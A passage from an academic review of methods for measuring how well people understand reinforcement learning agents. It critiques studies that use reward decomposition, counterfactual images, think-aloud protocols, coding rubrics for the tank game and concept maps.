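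| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

An agent's priorities cannot always be predicted from the points it earns for each action. Septon and colleagues also trained agents to play Pac-Man, in which the player clears a maze of pills while avoiding ghosts. Eating one of the few power pills temporarily turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them. A normal pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and a blue ghost at least 20. Yet the agent trained on these values concentrated on normal pills, because the maze contains so many of them. The researchers therefore watched each agent play several full games and inspected its Q-values before deciding which answers to count as correct. This was sensible, but it means the answer key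 depends partly on their judgement.

A similar check would be useful in other studies, because an agent may learn a different goal from the one its reward function defines, as the CoinRun agent did.

Different reward functions can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose a researcher assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

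where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole game the added terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state (taking Φ to be 0 at the end of the game). Every route gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. In the dragon game without discounting, Φ could be minus the distance to the dragon. The agent would then get an extra point for each step closer and lose one for each step away, and an observer could not tell from ideal play whether the reward function included this bonus. This transformation is called potential shaping. *STARC*, a framework for measuring how much reward functions differ, maps functions that differ only in this way to a single representative.

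The goals listed in a test have to lead to visibly different behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers ask for reward functions that do not overlap, but this is hard to achieve when one goal is a means to another. A Pac-Man agent whose goal is to eat blue ghosts has to eat power pills first. Someone who sees it head for a power pill needs to see what it does afterwards to know which of the two is its goal.

### Naming the object that matters most

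In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) asked participants which objects in Pac-Man mattered most to an agent's strategy. They trained three agents. The first received the game's usual rewards, which made blue ghosts the most valuable target. The second was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for each step it went without being caught by a ghost. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play. Some also saw a counterfactual image for each moment, a redrawn version of the screen intended to make the agent move in another direction. If an agent avoids the shortest path to a pill but takes it when a ghost is removed from the screen, the viewer can infer that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

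For each agent, participants chose up to two objects from a list of six. They earned a point if they chose the key object, either alone or with Pac-Man. The maximum score across the three agents was 3 points. Choosing one object at random for each agent would earn 0.5 points on average, and choosing two at random would earn 0.2.

Participants who saw no counterfactual images averaged 0.8 points. Those who saw images from an older method averaged 1.18, and those who saw images from the new method averaged 1.65. The new method's group scored significantly higher than both the group without images (p = .001) and the older method's group (p = .038).

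The researchers excluded people who had never looked at the counterfactual images, a rule that could not apply to the group that saw none. That group kept all 30 of its members, while the new method's group kept 23 of 30. Removing inattentive people mainly from the groups with explanations may have increased the difference.

Many of the images also misrepresented how the agents behave. Only 46% to 59% of the new method's images made the Pac-Man agents take the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% of the older method's. Participants still learned something from the images, perhaps by noticing which objects were altered. That would be enough to name the key object, but not to know how the agent reacts to it. A counterfactual question, such as what the agent would do if the ghost were gone, could have tested whether participants knew this.

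Participants then compared the agents in pairs, choosing which one should play for them if the goal was to score more points and which if the goal was to survive longer. To find the right answers, Huber and colleagues measured each agent's average score and survival time over 50 games. They dropped one of the six comparisons because its two agents survived almost equally long. Neither type of image significantly improved participants' choices.

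Huber and colleagues suggest that participants understood the strategies but did not know enough about Pac-Man to judge them. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, although an aggressive one can earn many points from blue ghosts. This explanation is plausible, and it means the comparison tests knowledge of the game as well as of the agent. But it cannot explain the result in *RACCER*, where the questions about cost and speed corresponded directly to the differences between the two agents. Those participants seem either not to have noticed the differences or to have forgotten which agent was which.

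The images did not make people more satisfied. After the first task, participants without images gave an average rating of 3.77 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than the 3.20 from those who saw the older method's images. A one-sided test of whether the new method's group was more satisfied than the group without images gave a p-value of .996, which indicates that its ratings were lower. Yet this group understood the agents best, and the group without images understood them least. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images, so the ratings may partly reflect picture quality.

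### Ranking the agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues asked about priorities more directly. For each pair of reward sources, such as speeding up and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. The study had 127 participants for the highway task and 159 for Pac-Man.

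The researchers compared two kinds of help. One was a better selection of scenes. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS picks states where the choice of action matters most, which on the highway meant the largest gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. The alternative was a random sample of the agent's play. The other kind of help was *reward decomposition*, which splits each Q-value into the parts that come from different reward sources:

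Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Bars represented these parts. Each of the four groups of participants saw one type of scene, either as videos without bars or as still images with them.

The bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only when participants had no bars. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars was not significantly better overall than combining the bars with randomly sampled scenes.

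This is strong evidence that people can read the bars, but weaker evidence that they understood the agents. The questions were about the reward sources named on the bars, so participants could often answer by finding the tallest bar. One participant wrote that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills followed by eating power pills". Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. A harder test would be to hide the bars and ask participants what the agent would do in a new conflict between two rewards.

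Questions about an agent's priorities could be difficult when two rewards were close in value. The Fast and Furious agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who saw both HIGHLIGHTS and bars got this order right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random scenes, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS videos alone and 18% for random videos alone. In Pac-Man, one agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills, and the four groups were right between 12% and 31% of the time. The researchers count the higher figures as a benefit of HIGHLIGHTS, but no group did better than guessing. Participants may have seen the agent eat many normal pills and reasonably concluded that it preferred them or had no preference.

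*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) also uses the highway environment, with three agents that have the same reward values as the first three in the table. Its counterfactuals change the agent's action but not the state. A video shows the car driving as the agent intended, while a red rectangle shows where the car would have gone if the agent had taken its second-best action and then followed its usual policy for seven more steps.

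In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one kind of explanation. In the second, each of 49 participants saw all three main kinds, and the combination always came last.

| Explanation | Accuracy, study 1 | Accuracy, study 2 | Confidence (out of 5), study 1 | Satisfaction (out of 7), study 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video summary | 31% | – | – | 5.40 |
| Counterfactual videos | 42% | 40% | 4.04 | 4.90 |
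| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 3.80 | 5.06 |
| Videos and bars together | 64% | 63% | 4.03 | 5.29 |

Combining the two explanations significantly improved accuracy in both studies. Practice could explain some of the gain in the second study, but not in the first, where each person used only one kind of explanation. The combination probably helps because the bars show the reward the agent expects and the videos show what it does to get it.

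The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing the guessing rate. Amitai and colleagues describe the results for videos alone and bars alone as better than random. That is true if participants had a third option, as in the earlier highway study, because guessing would then give 33% accuracy. If they could choose only between the two reward sources, guessing would give 50%, and every group except the combined one scored below that.

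Amitai and colleagues are also inconsistent about which agent was the hardest. They say that the combination helped most with Agent 1, and explain that this agent puts changing lanes first and the right-most lane second. But according to their list of rewards, Agent 1 earned 8 points for the right-most lane and 3 for changing lanes. The description fits Agent 3. Either the explanation or the label must be wrong, which makes the breakdown by agent less reliable than the overall result.

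Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between explanations in either study, despite large differences in accuracy. When participants in the second study ranked the three explanations, 28 of 49 put the counterfactual videos first, although these produced the lowest accuracy. The combination produced the highest accuracy, but 26 participants ranked it last, and some participants found it confusing.

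The ratings in Septon and colleagues' study followed a similar pattern. In the highway environment, neither confidence nor satisfaction differed between groups. In Pac-Man, the three groups that saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, bars or both gave average ratings of 5.34 to 5.39, compared with 4.93 for randomly chosen videos. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos alone were as satisfied as those who saw the bars, but significantly less accurate.

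### Scoring knowledge of a reward function

Questions about pairs of rewards reveal only part of what someone believes about a reward function. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed a set of four tests for reward functions that add up weighted features of a state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature, such as speed, and each w is its weight. In the *free response* test, participants describe in their own words what the robot takes into account and how important each factor is. In *feature sub-selection*, they choose features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and assign weights. In *preference elicitation*, they pick the best of several courses of action. In the *best demonstration* test, they carry out the task themselves as they think the reward function requires.

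The first two tests share a scoring rule. Let H be the set of features a participant names together with every comparison between them, such as "speed matters more than changing lanes", and let T be the corresponding true set. The score is

|H ∩ T| / |H ∪ T|

or the number of statements the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Take the Good Citizen, and leave crashes aside. The true set has three features and three comparisons. Someone who names all three features but swaps the two least important ones shares five statements with it, out of seven in total, and scores 0.71. Someone who gets everything right but adds an irrelevant fourth feature in last place scores only 0.6, because the extra feature brings three extra comparisons with it. The rule thus punishes a harmless addition more than a real mistake about priorities, unless the true set also lists comparisons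 with irrelevant features.

Preference elicitation is scored as the share of correct choices. For the best demonstration, the 2021 proposal compared the participant's total reward with the best possible total. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, added the worst possible total:

score = 1 − (R_best − R_person) / (R_best − R_worst)

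If the best route earns 10, the worst −10 and the participant's route 6, the score is 0.8. The worst route now scores 0 and the best 1. A route chosen without any knowledge may still score around 0.5 on average, so this test needs a baseline too.

Sanneman and colleagues used the best demonstration and a ranking of features in experiments with two sets of 45 participants. One set had to find a rewarding path through a 5 by 5 grid. A heat map explained the reward of each square, but it grouped squares together, which lost some detail. The more the map distorted the true rewards, the worse participants scored, with correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 for the ranking on two grids, and −0.68 and −0.63 for the demonstration. The strong correlations for the ranking may mostly show that people read the map correctly, because a distorted map leads a careful reader to a wrong ranking.

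In the other experiment, rewards depended on colours. Participants' rankings again got worse as distortion increased, but the quality of their demonstrations did not correlate significantly with distortion. Sanneman and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to the more complicated display. People's knowledge of what earns points did not reliably carry over to their choice of route.

*Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) supports this distinction. It applied factor analysis, a method for finding measures that rise and fall together, to four scores of this kind and identified two components. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) describes the first as how similar a person's features and weights are to the agent's, and the second as how similar their policies are. A study that uses only one type of question can therefore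 miss one of these two components of understanding a reward function.

More complicated reward functions are harder to understand by any of these tests. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that understanding fell and workload rose as the number of features increased. Showing people the reward function directly worked well at every level of complexity. Simplified versions that grouped features were the next most effective and reduced workload when there were many features.

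These tests have a reliable ground truth because the researchers wrote the reward function. For the same reason, they are a weaker measure of how well participants understand a trained agent. A participant could learn the CoinRun reward function perfectly, demonstrate an ideal route to the coin and still be wrong about where the agent would go.

### Sensible goals and informative lists

People bring expectations about goals to all of these tasks. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, report that one observer thought an agent was trying to reach an exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function did not include safety. Such an observer will answer correctly without having learned anything if the agent's real goal happens to be the sensible one. Gyevnar and Towers therefore suggest including goals that seem irrational to people, such as a soldier's goal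 of dying as soon as possible. Towers and colleagues trained one agent to lose a life quickly, and people given only a description of its next action chose "survive" far more often than "lose a life".

Chance is a poor baseline here, as it is for next-action questions. If most people guess that an agent's goal is survival, their guesses will usually be right for an agent that tries to survive and usually wrong for one that tries to die. Researchers can measure this bias by asking some participants to choose a goal before they have seen the agent.

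The list also gives participants information. Someone who would never have thought of blue ghosts may recognise them as the answer when they see them in a list of six objects. Participants can also use superficial clues to eliminate options. Towers and colleagues' fourth goal was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign in the explanation was enough to identify it. A list can also only contain goals that the researchers thought of. If "get to the right-hand end" is missing, a participant who has correctly worked out the CoinRun agent's goal has to choose a wrong answer.

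Sanneman and Shah's free response test avoids these problems, but someone has to decide which features a participant's sentences refer to. A study can use both formats by asking for a description first and showing the list afterwards. Comparing the two answers would indicate how much the participant knew before seeing the list.

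## Think-aloud, interviews and written descriptions

People who answer in their own words can express beliefs that a researcher would never have listed as an answer option, such as that an agent is afraid of something. However, people may describe their thinking inaccurately, and the researcher may misjudge what they say when turning it into data.

### Ways of asking

In a concurrent think-aloud study, participants say whatever comes to mind while they work on a task. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, a study of how programmers read code, instructs participants to voice every thought, even if it seems irrelevant. If someone is silent for more than 20 seconds, the experimenter asks, "What are you thinking?" With an RL agent, the task could be to watch it play or to predict its moves. Thinking aloud captures beliefs as they form, including those that a participant soon drops and would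 leave out of a summary.

Having to talk might change how people think. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, tested this with a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud and gave 60 others no such instruction. On the same problems, people who thought aloud took longer (125 seconds against 118, p = .008) and solved slightly fewer (49% against 53%, p = .067). The same problems were hard for both groups. An earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies, which Wurgaft and colleagues cite, found no evidence that the instruction changes behaviour. A bigger problem was that only 541 of the 640 people produced usable recordings, mainly because the others said little or nothing relevant.

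How much talking disturbs people's thinking depends on what they have to report. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that it has little effect when people voice thoughts they already have in words. Describing an image takes some extra work. Thinking changes when people must report information they would not otherwise have attended to, such as the reasons for their actions.

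Questions during the task often ask for such reasons. After each prediction in the tank game, Anderson and colleagues asked participants why they thought the tank would attack that object. This gave them a reason from every participant at every decision, which free talk would not have done. But someone who has to justify 14 predictions may start to look for rules that a casual observer would not consider.

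Retrospective questions avoid this because they come after the task, but the answers depend on memory. Ericsson and Simon point out that people remember little about individual trials after a long series. If a researcher asks how they did the tasks in general, they may construct an account from whatever they remember. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends asking prepared questions immediately after the task.

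In a structured interview, the researcher can also follow up on vague answers. Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether participants who wrote "biggest threat" meant the object with the most health and firepower or were following a gut feeling, but an interviewer could have asked. However, a follow-up question can suggest an answer. Someone who has never thought about the tank's own health may start to do so when asked whether it matters.

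Self-explanation shows how people's beliefs about a system fit together, but *Measures for explainable AI* reports that it also improves their understanding of the system. A researcher who wants both a self-explanation and a set of predictions should collect the predictions first, since explaining may change the mental model that the predictions are meant to measure.

### Can people report their own thinking?

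Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how far to trust people's reports of their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people answer fluently, but they rely on a general theory of what would plausibly cause such behaviour. Their explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

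In one of their examples, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Writers who believed they had a free choice moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that it had changed. Someone who revises a belief about the tank after the eighth decision could make the same mistake, so an interview at the end of a session is a poor way to find out how a mental model developed.

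Ericsson and Simon replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for. People can report what they were attending to, but they have to infer the answer to a question about something they never attended to. Ericsson and Simon used this to explain the inaccurate reports that others had found. They also suggested that naming particular subgoals is better evidence of having used them to solve a problem than just saying yes when asked. If the named subgoals fit the rest of a person's behaviour, the answer is much harder to explain unless the person remembers using them.

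The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, since both accept that people asked for their reasons may give plausible ones rather than the real ones. For research on RL agents, it matters whether participants are describing the agent or explaining their own predictions. A researcher can check "The tank prefers large forts" against the policy without settling whether introspection is reliable. Nisbett and Wilson's argument applies when participants are asked "Why did you predict that?" For example, a participant may click on a fort on a hunch, then see on the map that it has the lowest health and give that as the reason.

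The researcher can test a participant's stated reason by comparing it with the participant's other answers, as Ericsson and Simon suggest. Someone who says that the tank attacks the weakest enemy should predict that it will do so on other maps too. If the predictions do not follow the stated rule, the participant is using some other belief to make them, and a score based on the description alone would not reflect that belief.

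### From sentences to points

Researchers usually begin by splitting each answer into statements that express one idea. For example, "It goes for big forts because they are worth more" contains one belief about the agent's targets and another about its goal. The researchers then write a list of codes, each with a definition and an example, and assign the codes to the statements. Two people independently code a sample of the answers and compare results. If they agree well enough, one of them codes the rest.

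There are several ways to calculate agreement, and they can give very different results. Suppose that two coders read 25 descriptions and mark those that mention a certain belief (the numbers are invented):

| | Common belief | Rare belief |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it | 12 | 1 |
| Only coder A marks it | 1 | 1 |
| Only coder B marks it | 1 | 1 |
| Neither marks it | 11 | 22 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
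| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Jaccard index | 86% | 33% |

Raw agreement is the share of descriptions that the coders treated alike. It is high for the rare belief mainly because most descriptions do not mention it. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this in the same way as the earlier correction for guessing:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. For the rare belief, each coder marked 2 of 25 descriptions, or 8%. Two people marking descriptions at random at that rate would agree on 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.46. The *Jaccard index* ignores the descriptions that neither coder marked. It divides the number that both marked by the number that at least one marked, here 1 out of 3.

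Coding shows which beliefs people expressed. To get a score, researchers also need a rubric that lists how many points each belief is worth, and to write it they have to decide what a good mental model of the agent contains.

### Describing the tank

Anderson and colleagues made the best-known attempt to score such descriptions for an RL agent in their study of the tank game. They studied 124 people in two-hour sessions at Oregon State University in September and October 2018. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games. Dodge and Burnett (2020) explain in *Position* that the team chose prediction and retrospection because these seemed best suited to quantitative study.

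After a 20-minute tutorial with three practice decisions, participants worked through the 14 decisions. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw reward bars, maps of what most affected the Q-values (saliency maps), or both. The group with both was shown more than the other two explanations combined, because it could look at four rows of maps, while the group with maps alone saw only the row for the action the tank had taken.

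At the end, the researchers asked everyone to "describe the steps in the agent's approach or method". The rubric gave 25 points for each of the designers' four concepts, splitting the last into two halves. It also had small bonuses and deductions, of which these are the main ones:

| What the description says about the agent | Points |
|---|---|
| It follows a consistent rule | 25 |
| It maximises its score | 25 |
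| It attacks enemies and not friends | 25 |
| It generally prefers large targets | 12.5 |
| It generally prefers healthy targets | 12.5 |
| It passes over enemy tanks | +10 |
| It expects too many penalties for harming friends | +10 |
| It takes future decisions into account | +5 |
| It behaves differently when close to death | +5 |
| It tries to keep itself alive | −15 |
| It has some other wrong objective | −15 |
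| It goes for weak targets | −5 |

Someone who wrote "It always attacks the enemy worth the most points, usually a big fort, but it tries to stay alive" would score 72.5. They would get 25 points for each of the first three concepts and 12.5 for large targets, and lose 15 for saying that the agent tries to stay alive.

Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, applied 18 codes to 20% of the 124 descriptions and reached 90.2% agreement. They cite Jaccard for this figure and don't report kappa. If the figure is a Jaccard index, it is impressive, because that index doesn't count it as agreement when both researchers leave a code out. But it is a single figure for all 18 codes, and it mostly reflects the common ones, because a belief that eight people expressed would turn up in only one or two of the about 25 descriptions they coded.

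The team set the point values before coding the full set of descriptions, so it could not adjust them to favour a group. It also tried other values for the bonuses and deductions, and these changes had little effect on the comparison between groups.

### Which groups differed

People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = .005). The published variance figures imply a gap of about 23 points, nearly the value of one of the four concepts. Anderson and colleagues also found a significant difference between everyone who had seen reward bars, with or without maps, and everyone who had not (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .086). The first two results would remain significant after a standard correction for three tests.

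Anderson and colleagues conclude that both maps and bars were needed for a significant improvement over no explanation. However, they report no test of bars alone against no explanation, or of both explanations against bars alone, and only the second test could show that adding maps to the bars helps. The evidence that reward bars led people to write better descriptions is good, but the evidence for the maps is much weaker. People who saw the bars also rated the mental demand significantly higher than people who saw only maps (p = .007).

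The researchers also picked out four codes on which the groups seemed to differ. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars, as had 9 of the 13 who said that it looks ahead. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants saw each type of explanation, so splits as uneven as 9 to 4 or 10 to 5 would occur by chance roughly one time in four.

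The remaining code concerned a flaw in the agent, which Anderson and colleagues call paranoia. During training, the tank sometimes explored by acting at random and hit its friends, so its Q-values came to include the penalties for doing so. The random moves stopped after training, but the Q-values stayed the same, so they still predicted heavy losses from hitting friends even when the tank was attacking an enemy. Only eight people mentioned this, and all eight had seen reward bars.

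That split is unlikely to be chance (an exact test gives about p = .006). The bars showed the expected losses, while people without them had little chance of discovering the flaw, because the trained tank never attacked a friend if it had an alternative. The other 54 people who saw bars did not mention the flaw. Some may have noticed the strange values but not thought them worth writing down. A direct question about the bars could have revealed this.

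### Predicting the same tank

The group that wrote better descriptions did not predict better overall. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, people with both explanations had the lowest accuracy of the four groups and people with none had the highest. Anderson and colleagues think people with both explanations had too much information. At decision 6, the tank attacked the enemy with the lowest health. One participant without explanations predicted this for that reason, while one with both considered the tank's own health, then who was a friend, and chose the wrong target.

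The timing fits this account. At every decision, having both explanations added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier conference version, reports that people with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some of their errors may therefore reflect the eight-minute limit more than a poor mental model.

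The pattern is weak evidence, because the article reports no significance test of prediction accuracy. If all four groups were equally good, there would be about a 10% chance that one particular group came first while another particular group came last at three or more of 14 decisions. There are 12 ways to choose the first-place and last-place groups, so at least one pair would probably show this pattern by chance. The later reanalysis with partial credit found no significant differences between the groups.

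A more convincing pattern involves enemy tanks, which appeared at decisions 3, 4 and 7. The agent ignored them unless there was no other enemy. Many participants expected it to stop an enemy tank from destroying a friendly city, and 77% predicted wrongly at decision 4. The two groups with reward bars did best on all three decisions. None of the six types of reward concerned tanks, so people could see from the bars why the agent ignored the tanks.

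Accuracy depended much more on the situation than on the explanation. Nearly everyone was right at decision 5, where there was only one enemy. At decisions 10 and 12, where the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. Participants did not improve over the session, which Dodge and Burnett attribute to limited exposure, since 14 decisions are a tiny sample of the agent's behaviour.

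The written reasons show how people arrived at their predictions. Two researchers applied six codes to a fifth of them and agreed more than 80% of the time. People who had seen reward bars often began by predicting the next explanation, for example by guessing which object would have the tallest bars. On average, they did this 3.3 to 3.5 times in 14 decisions, compared with 1.0 for people with maps alone. Those with bars alone also referred to the current map significantly less than any other group. An explanation can apparently draw attention away from the game, and it is unclear whether these participants benefited.

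The reasons participants wrote also give some evidence on whether people predict what they would do themselves. In every group, participants said they were doing this less than once in 14 decisions on average. This is only weak evidence that they weren't, because they may have imagined being in the tank without writing it down.

### What the rubric rewards

People could score well on the descriptions without having seen the agent. For example, "It always attacks an enemy to get the most points" covers three of the four concepts and is worth 75 points, but someone who had only read the rules could have written it. It also does not say which of two enemies the tank will attack, which was the difficult part of most predictions. A group that described the agent before watching it would have shown how many points came from such common sense.

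The rubric also reflects the behavior the designers intended, which the trained agent did not always follow. The rubric gave 12.5 points for saying that the agent prefers healthy targets, but at decision 6 the tank attacked the least healthy enemy, and at decisions 10 and 12 it passed over the strongest. The top-scoring description, from someone who saw both explanations, said the agent had decided to "always attack the largest base with the most health". That rule mispredicts decision 6. A participant who learned from decision 6 and wrote that the tank attacks weak enemies would have lost 5 points.

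The preference for healthy targets may still hold across many games, which is all the rubric requires. The researchers could have checked this by counting how often the tank attacked the healthier of two similar enemies in the 16,855 games they had already processed to set the brightness of the saliency maps. They could then have based the rubric on the policy and set the points for each rule by how many decisions it explains.

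People who write well also have an advantage when scored on written descriptions. Every correct belief adds points, so a long answer has more chances to score, and a belief that someone holds but leaves out counts as missing under the rubric. *Understanding the human in the design of cyber-human discovery systems* (2020), which discusses how to study astronomers at work, notes that any verbal report depends on having suitable words, and that experts' larger vocabulary can also get in the way.

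The tank study offers weak evidence of this. Among participants without explanations, experience with strategy games correlated with description scores (r = 0.44) but hardly at all with prediction scores (r = 0.09). Gamers may have understood the agent better in ways that the 14 predictions did not detect, or they may have been used to talking about health, damage and targets. In the two groups with reward bars, the positive correlation with description scores disappeared (−0.02 and −0.19), as one would expect if the bars gave participants either the knowledge or the vocabulary.

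Reward bars may therefore have taught people how the agent decides, or they may have taught them to describe it in terms of rewards, which the rubric happened to favour. The better predictions about enemy tanks support the first reading, at least for that part of the agent's behaviour. Researchers could test that reading more generally by having other people predict the agent's moves from the descriptions alone, because a fluent but empty description would not help them.

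### Watching an agent learn

Hilpert and colleagues used open answers for a different purpose. They wanted to know what people believe about an agent that is still learning, and had no list of correct beliefs to compare the answers with. In their first study, nine people thought aloud while watching videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Five of them had some knowledge of RL. The researchers extracted 264 statements and sorted them into four themes:

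- the agent's goals
- its knowledge
- how it makes decisions
- how it learns

The counts for these themes add up to 127, less than half of the statements. Hilpert and colleagues mention other themes that were too rare to stand alone, such as perception and feelings, but do not say how many statements those covered.

The way the researchers ran the sessions affected what people said. Participants who watched each learning process in three clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched it in one long video. One of the two questions was "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?", and participants described an agent that remembers, realises and wants things. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that the question and the human-like figure on the screen may have encouraged such descriptions.

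For the second study, which they call confirmatory, the researchers replaced the figure with a cleaning robot, added a robot arm that pushes a box of medication across a table, and used an online questionnaire instead of interviews. Thirty-four people watched clips from the early, middle and late stages of each robot's training. After every clip, they rated how relevant each of the four themes was to the robot's learning and answered an open question about each theme, such as what goals they thought the robot had. The researchers sorted the 1,105 statements in the 816 answers into four subgroups per theme.

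The answers changed sensibly over time, and by the last clips participants had almost stopped saying that the robot lacked knowledge. Participants also estimated how much of the task each robot had learned. These estimates followed the robots' real progress, putting the cleaning robot ahead early on and the arm ahead later. This is the only part of the study that compares people's beliefs with a ground truth.

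The second study is better evidence of how beliefs vary within each of the four themes than of whether people would organise their thoughts by those themes unprompted. The questionnaire asked about each theme by name, so participants' answers were almost bound to fit. Participants rated all four as more relevant than the neutral midpoint, but there was no fifth theme, such as the robot's feelings, to show whether they would have rated anything lower. Participants also learned each robot's objectives and rewards from a briefing before they described its goals.

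A single researcher did most of the coding. The team followed a tradition of qualitative research that values one person's close reading, and checked the themes in 30 hours of discussion with senior colleagues and in a workshop for 26 people. That may be enough for discovering themes, but it does not show that another coder would assign the statements to the same themes. Hilpert and colleagues suggest measuring agreement between coders in future work.

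Their categories could also be the basis of an accuracy test. One observer thought that the cleaning robot had split the room into four quadrants and learned where the obstacles were. The robot used a simple form of RL that stores a separate value for each action in each square, so it did not represent quadrants. A researcher who knows the algorithm could mark such statements as right or wrong. This would measure how well people understand the learning process, which none of the tests of a finished policy does.

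### The labour of coding

Open questions can produce a large number of answers. With 124 participants and 14 decisions, the tank study could produce up to 1,736 reasons for predictions, plus the final descriptions. Recorded speech takes even longer to code. In Wurgaft and colleagues' puzzle study, coders needed 8 hours and 15 minutes for 50 transcripts, or about ten minutes each. At that pace, all 4,947 transcripts would have taken 816 hours.

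Wurgaft and colleagues used language models for the coding instead. The best of the seven they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coded the full set in under two hours for $74. For all seven, agreement with the human coders was significantly lower than agreement between the humans. Newer models may well do better, but descriptions of an agent are less structured than arithmetic, where a program can check each step that the model records. Anyone who uses a model to code descriptions should still have two people code a sample, and compare the model with both.

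Researchers can also save labour by asking fewer people. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests collecting detailed accounts from a representative 10 to 12 participants. If participants with better mental models also perform better on a task, later studies can measure performance alone. A dozen people may be enough to uncover beliefs that the researchers had not expected, but they are too few to measure this relationship precisely. With 12 participants, even a correlation of 0.5 between description and prediction scores would not be statistically significant.

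## Diagrams, card sorting and comparison with an expert's account

Researchers who code a written description have to work out which beliefs each sentence expresses. A diagram leaves them much less to interpret, because the participant names the parts of the agent's decision process and links them. Participants can also sort cards, rate how closely ideas are related, or correct an explanation that someone else wrote.

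Very few studies, if any, use these methods with RL agents. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, cite drawing and sorting studies of recommender systems, voice assistants and driver-assistance functions, but none of an agent like the tank. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI and found that the type of system and the customs of a research community shaped the choice of method more than theory did, which may explain the gap. Much of the evidence on how to score diagrams comes from science classrooms.

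### Drawing a concept map

The most developed form of diagram is the concept map. *On the Use of Concept Maps as an Assessment Tool in Science* (Ruiz Primo, 2000) describes it as a set of nodes, which stand for concepts, joined by labelled lines that state how the concepts are related. Two nodes and the line between them form a *proposition*, the smallest part of the map that a researcher can judge true or false. Reversing the direction of a line can change whether the proposition is true. For example, an arrow labelled "decides" from "expected reward" to "target" is a correct statement about the tank, but would be false if reversed.

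*The Theory Underlying Concept Maps and How to Construct Them* (Novak and Cañas, 2006) recommends drawing a concept map to answer a particular question. For the tank, the question could be "How does the agent choose its target?" Without one, participants might map the rules of the game instead.

Researchers also have to decide whether to give participants a blank page, a list of concepts, or a nearly complete map with gaps. *On The Validity Of Concept Map-Base Assessment Interpretations* (Ruiz-Primo, Shavelson and Schultz, 1997) lists six kinds of task and eight optional constraints, which give more than 1,500 combinations. Some of these choices matter little. In an earlier study by the same group, students scored similarly whether they chose their own ten concepts or were given ten by the researchers.

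Ruiz-Primo, Schultz and colleagues (1998) compared filling in gaps in a map with drawing one from scratch. Students scored close to the maximum on the maps with gaps, but the maps they drew from scratch showed that their knowledge was incomplete. Because of this ceiling effect, a researcher who used only the easier format would have concluded that the students knew the subject well. With an RL agent, a ready-made map could also teach participants that the agent considers future rewards, which many people in the tank study never mentioned.

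Drawing a map from scratch takes practice. Ruiz Primo's training programme lasts about 50 minutes, compared with 20 for the tutorial in the tank study. More than 300 high school students have learned to make maps through the programme, and in samples of their work every student labelled the lines and over 96% produced at least one valid proposition. Meeting these criteria is weak evidence that a map captures a student's understanding, since someone who still finds the format awkward may leave out beliefs they could easily have said aloud.

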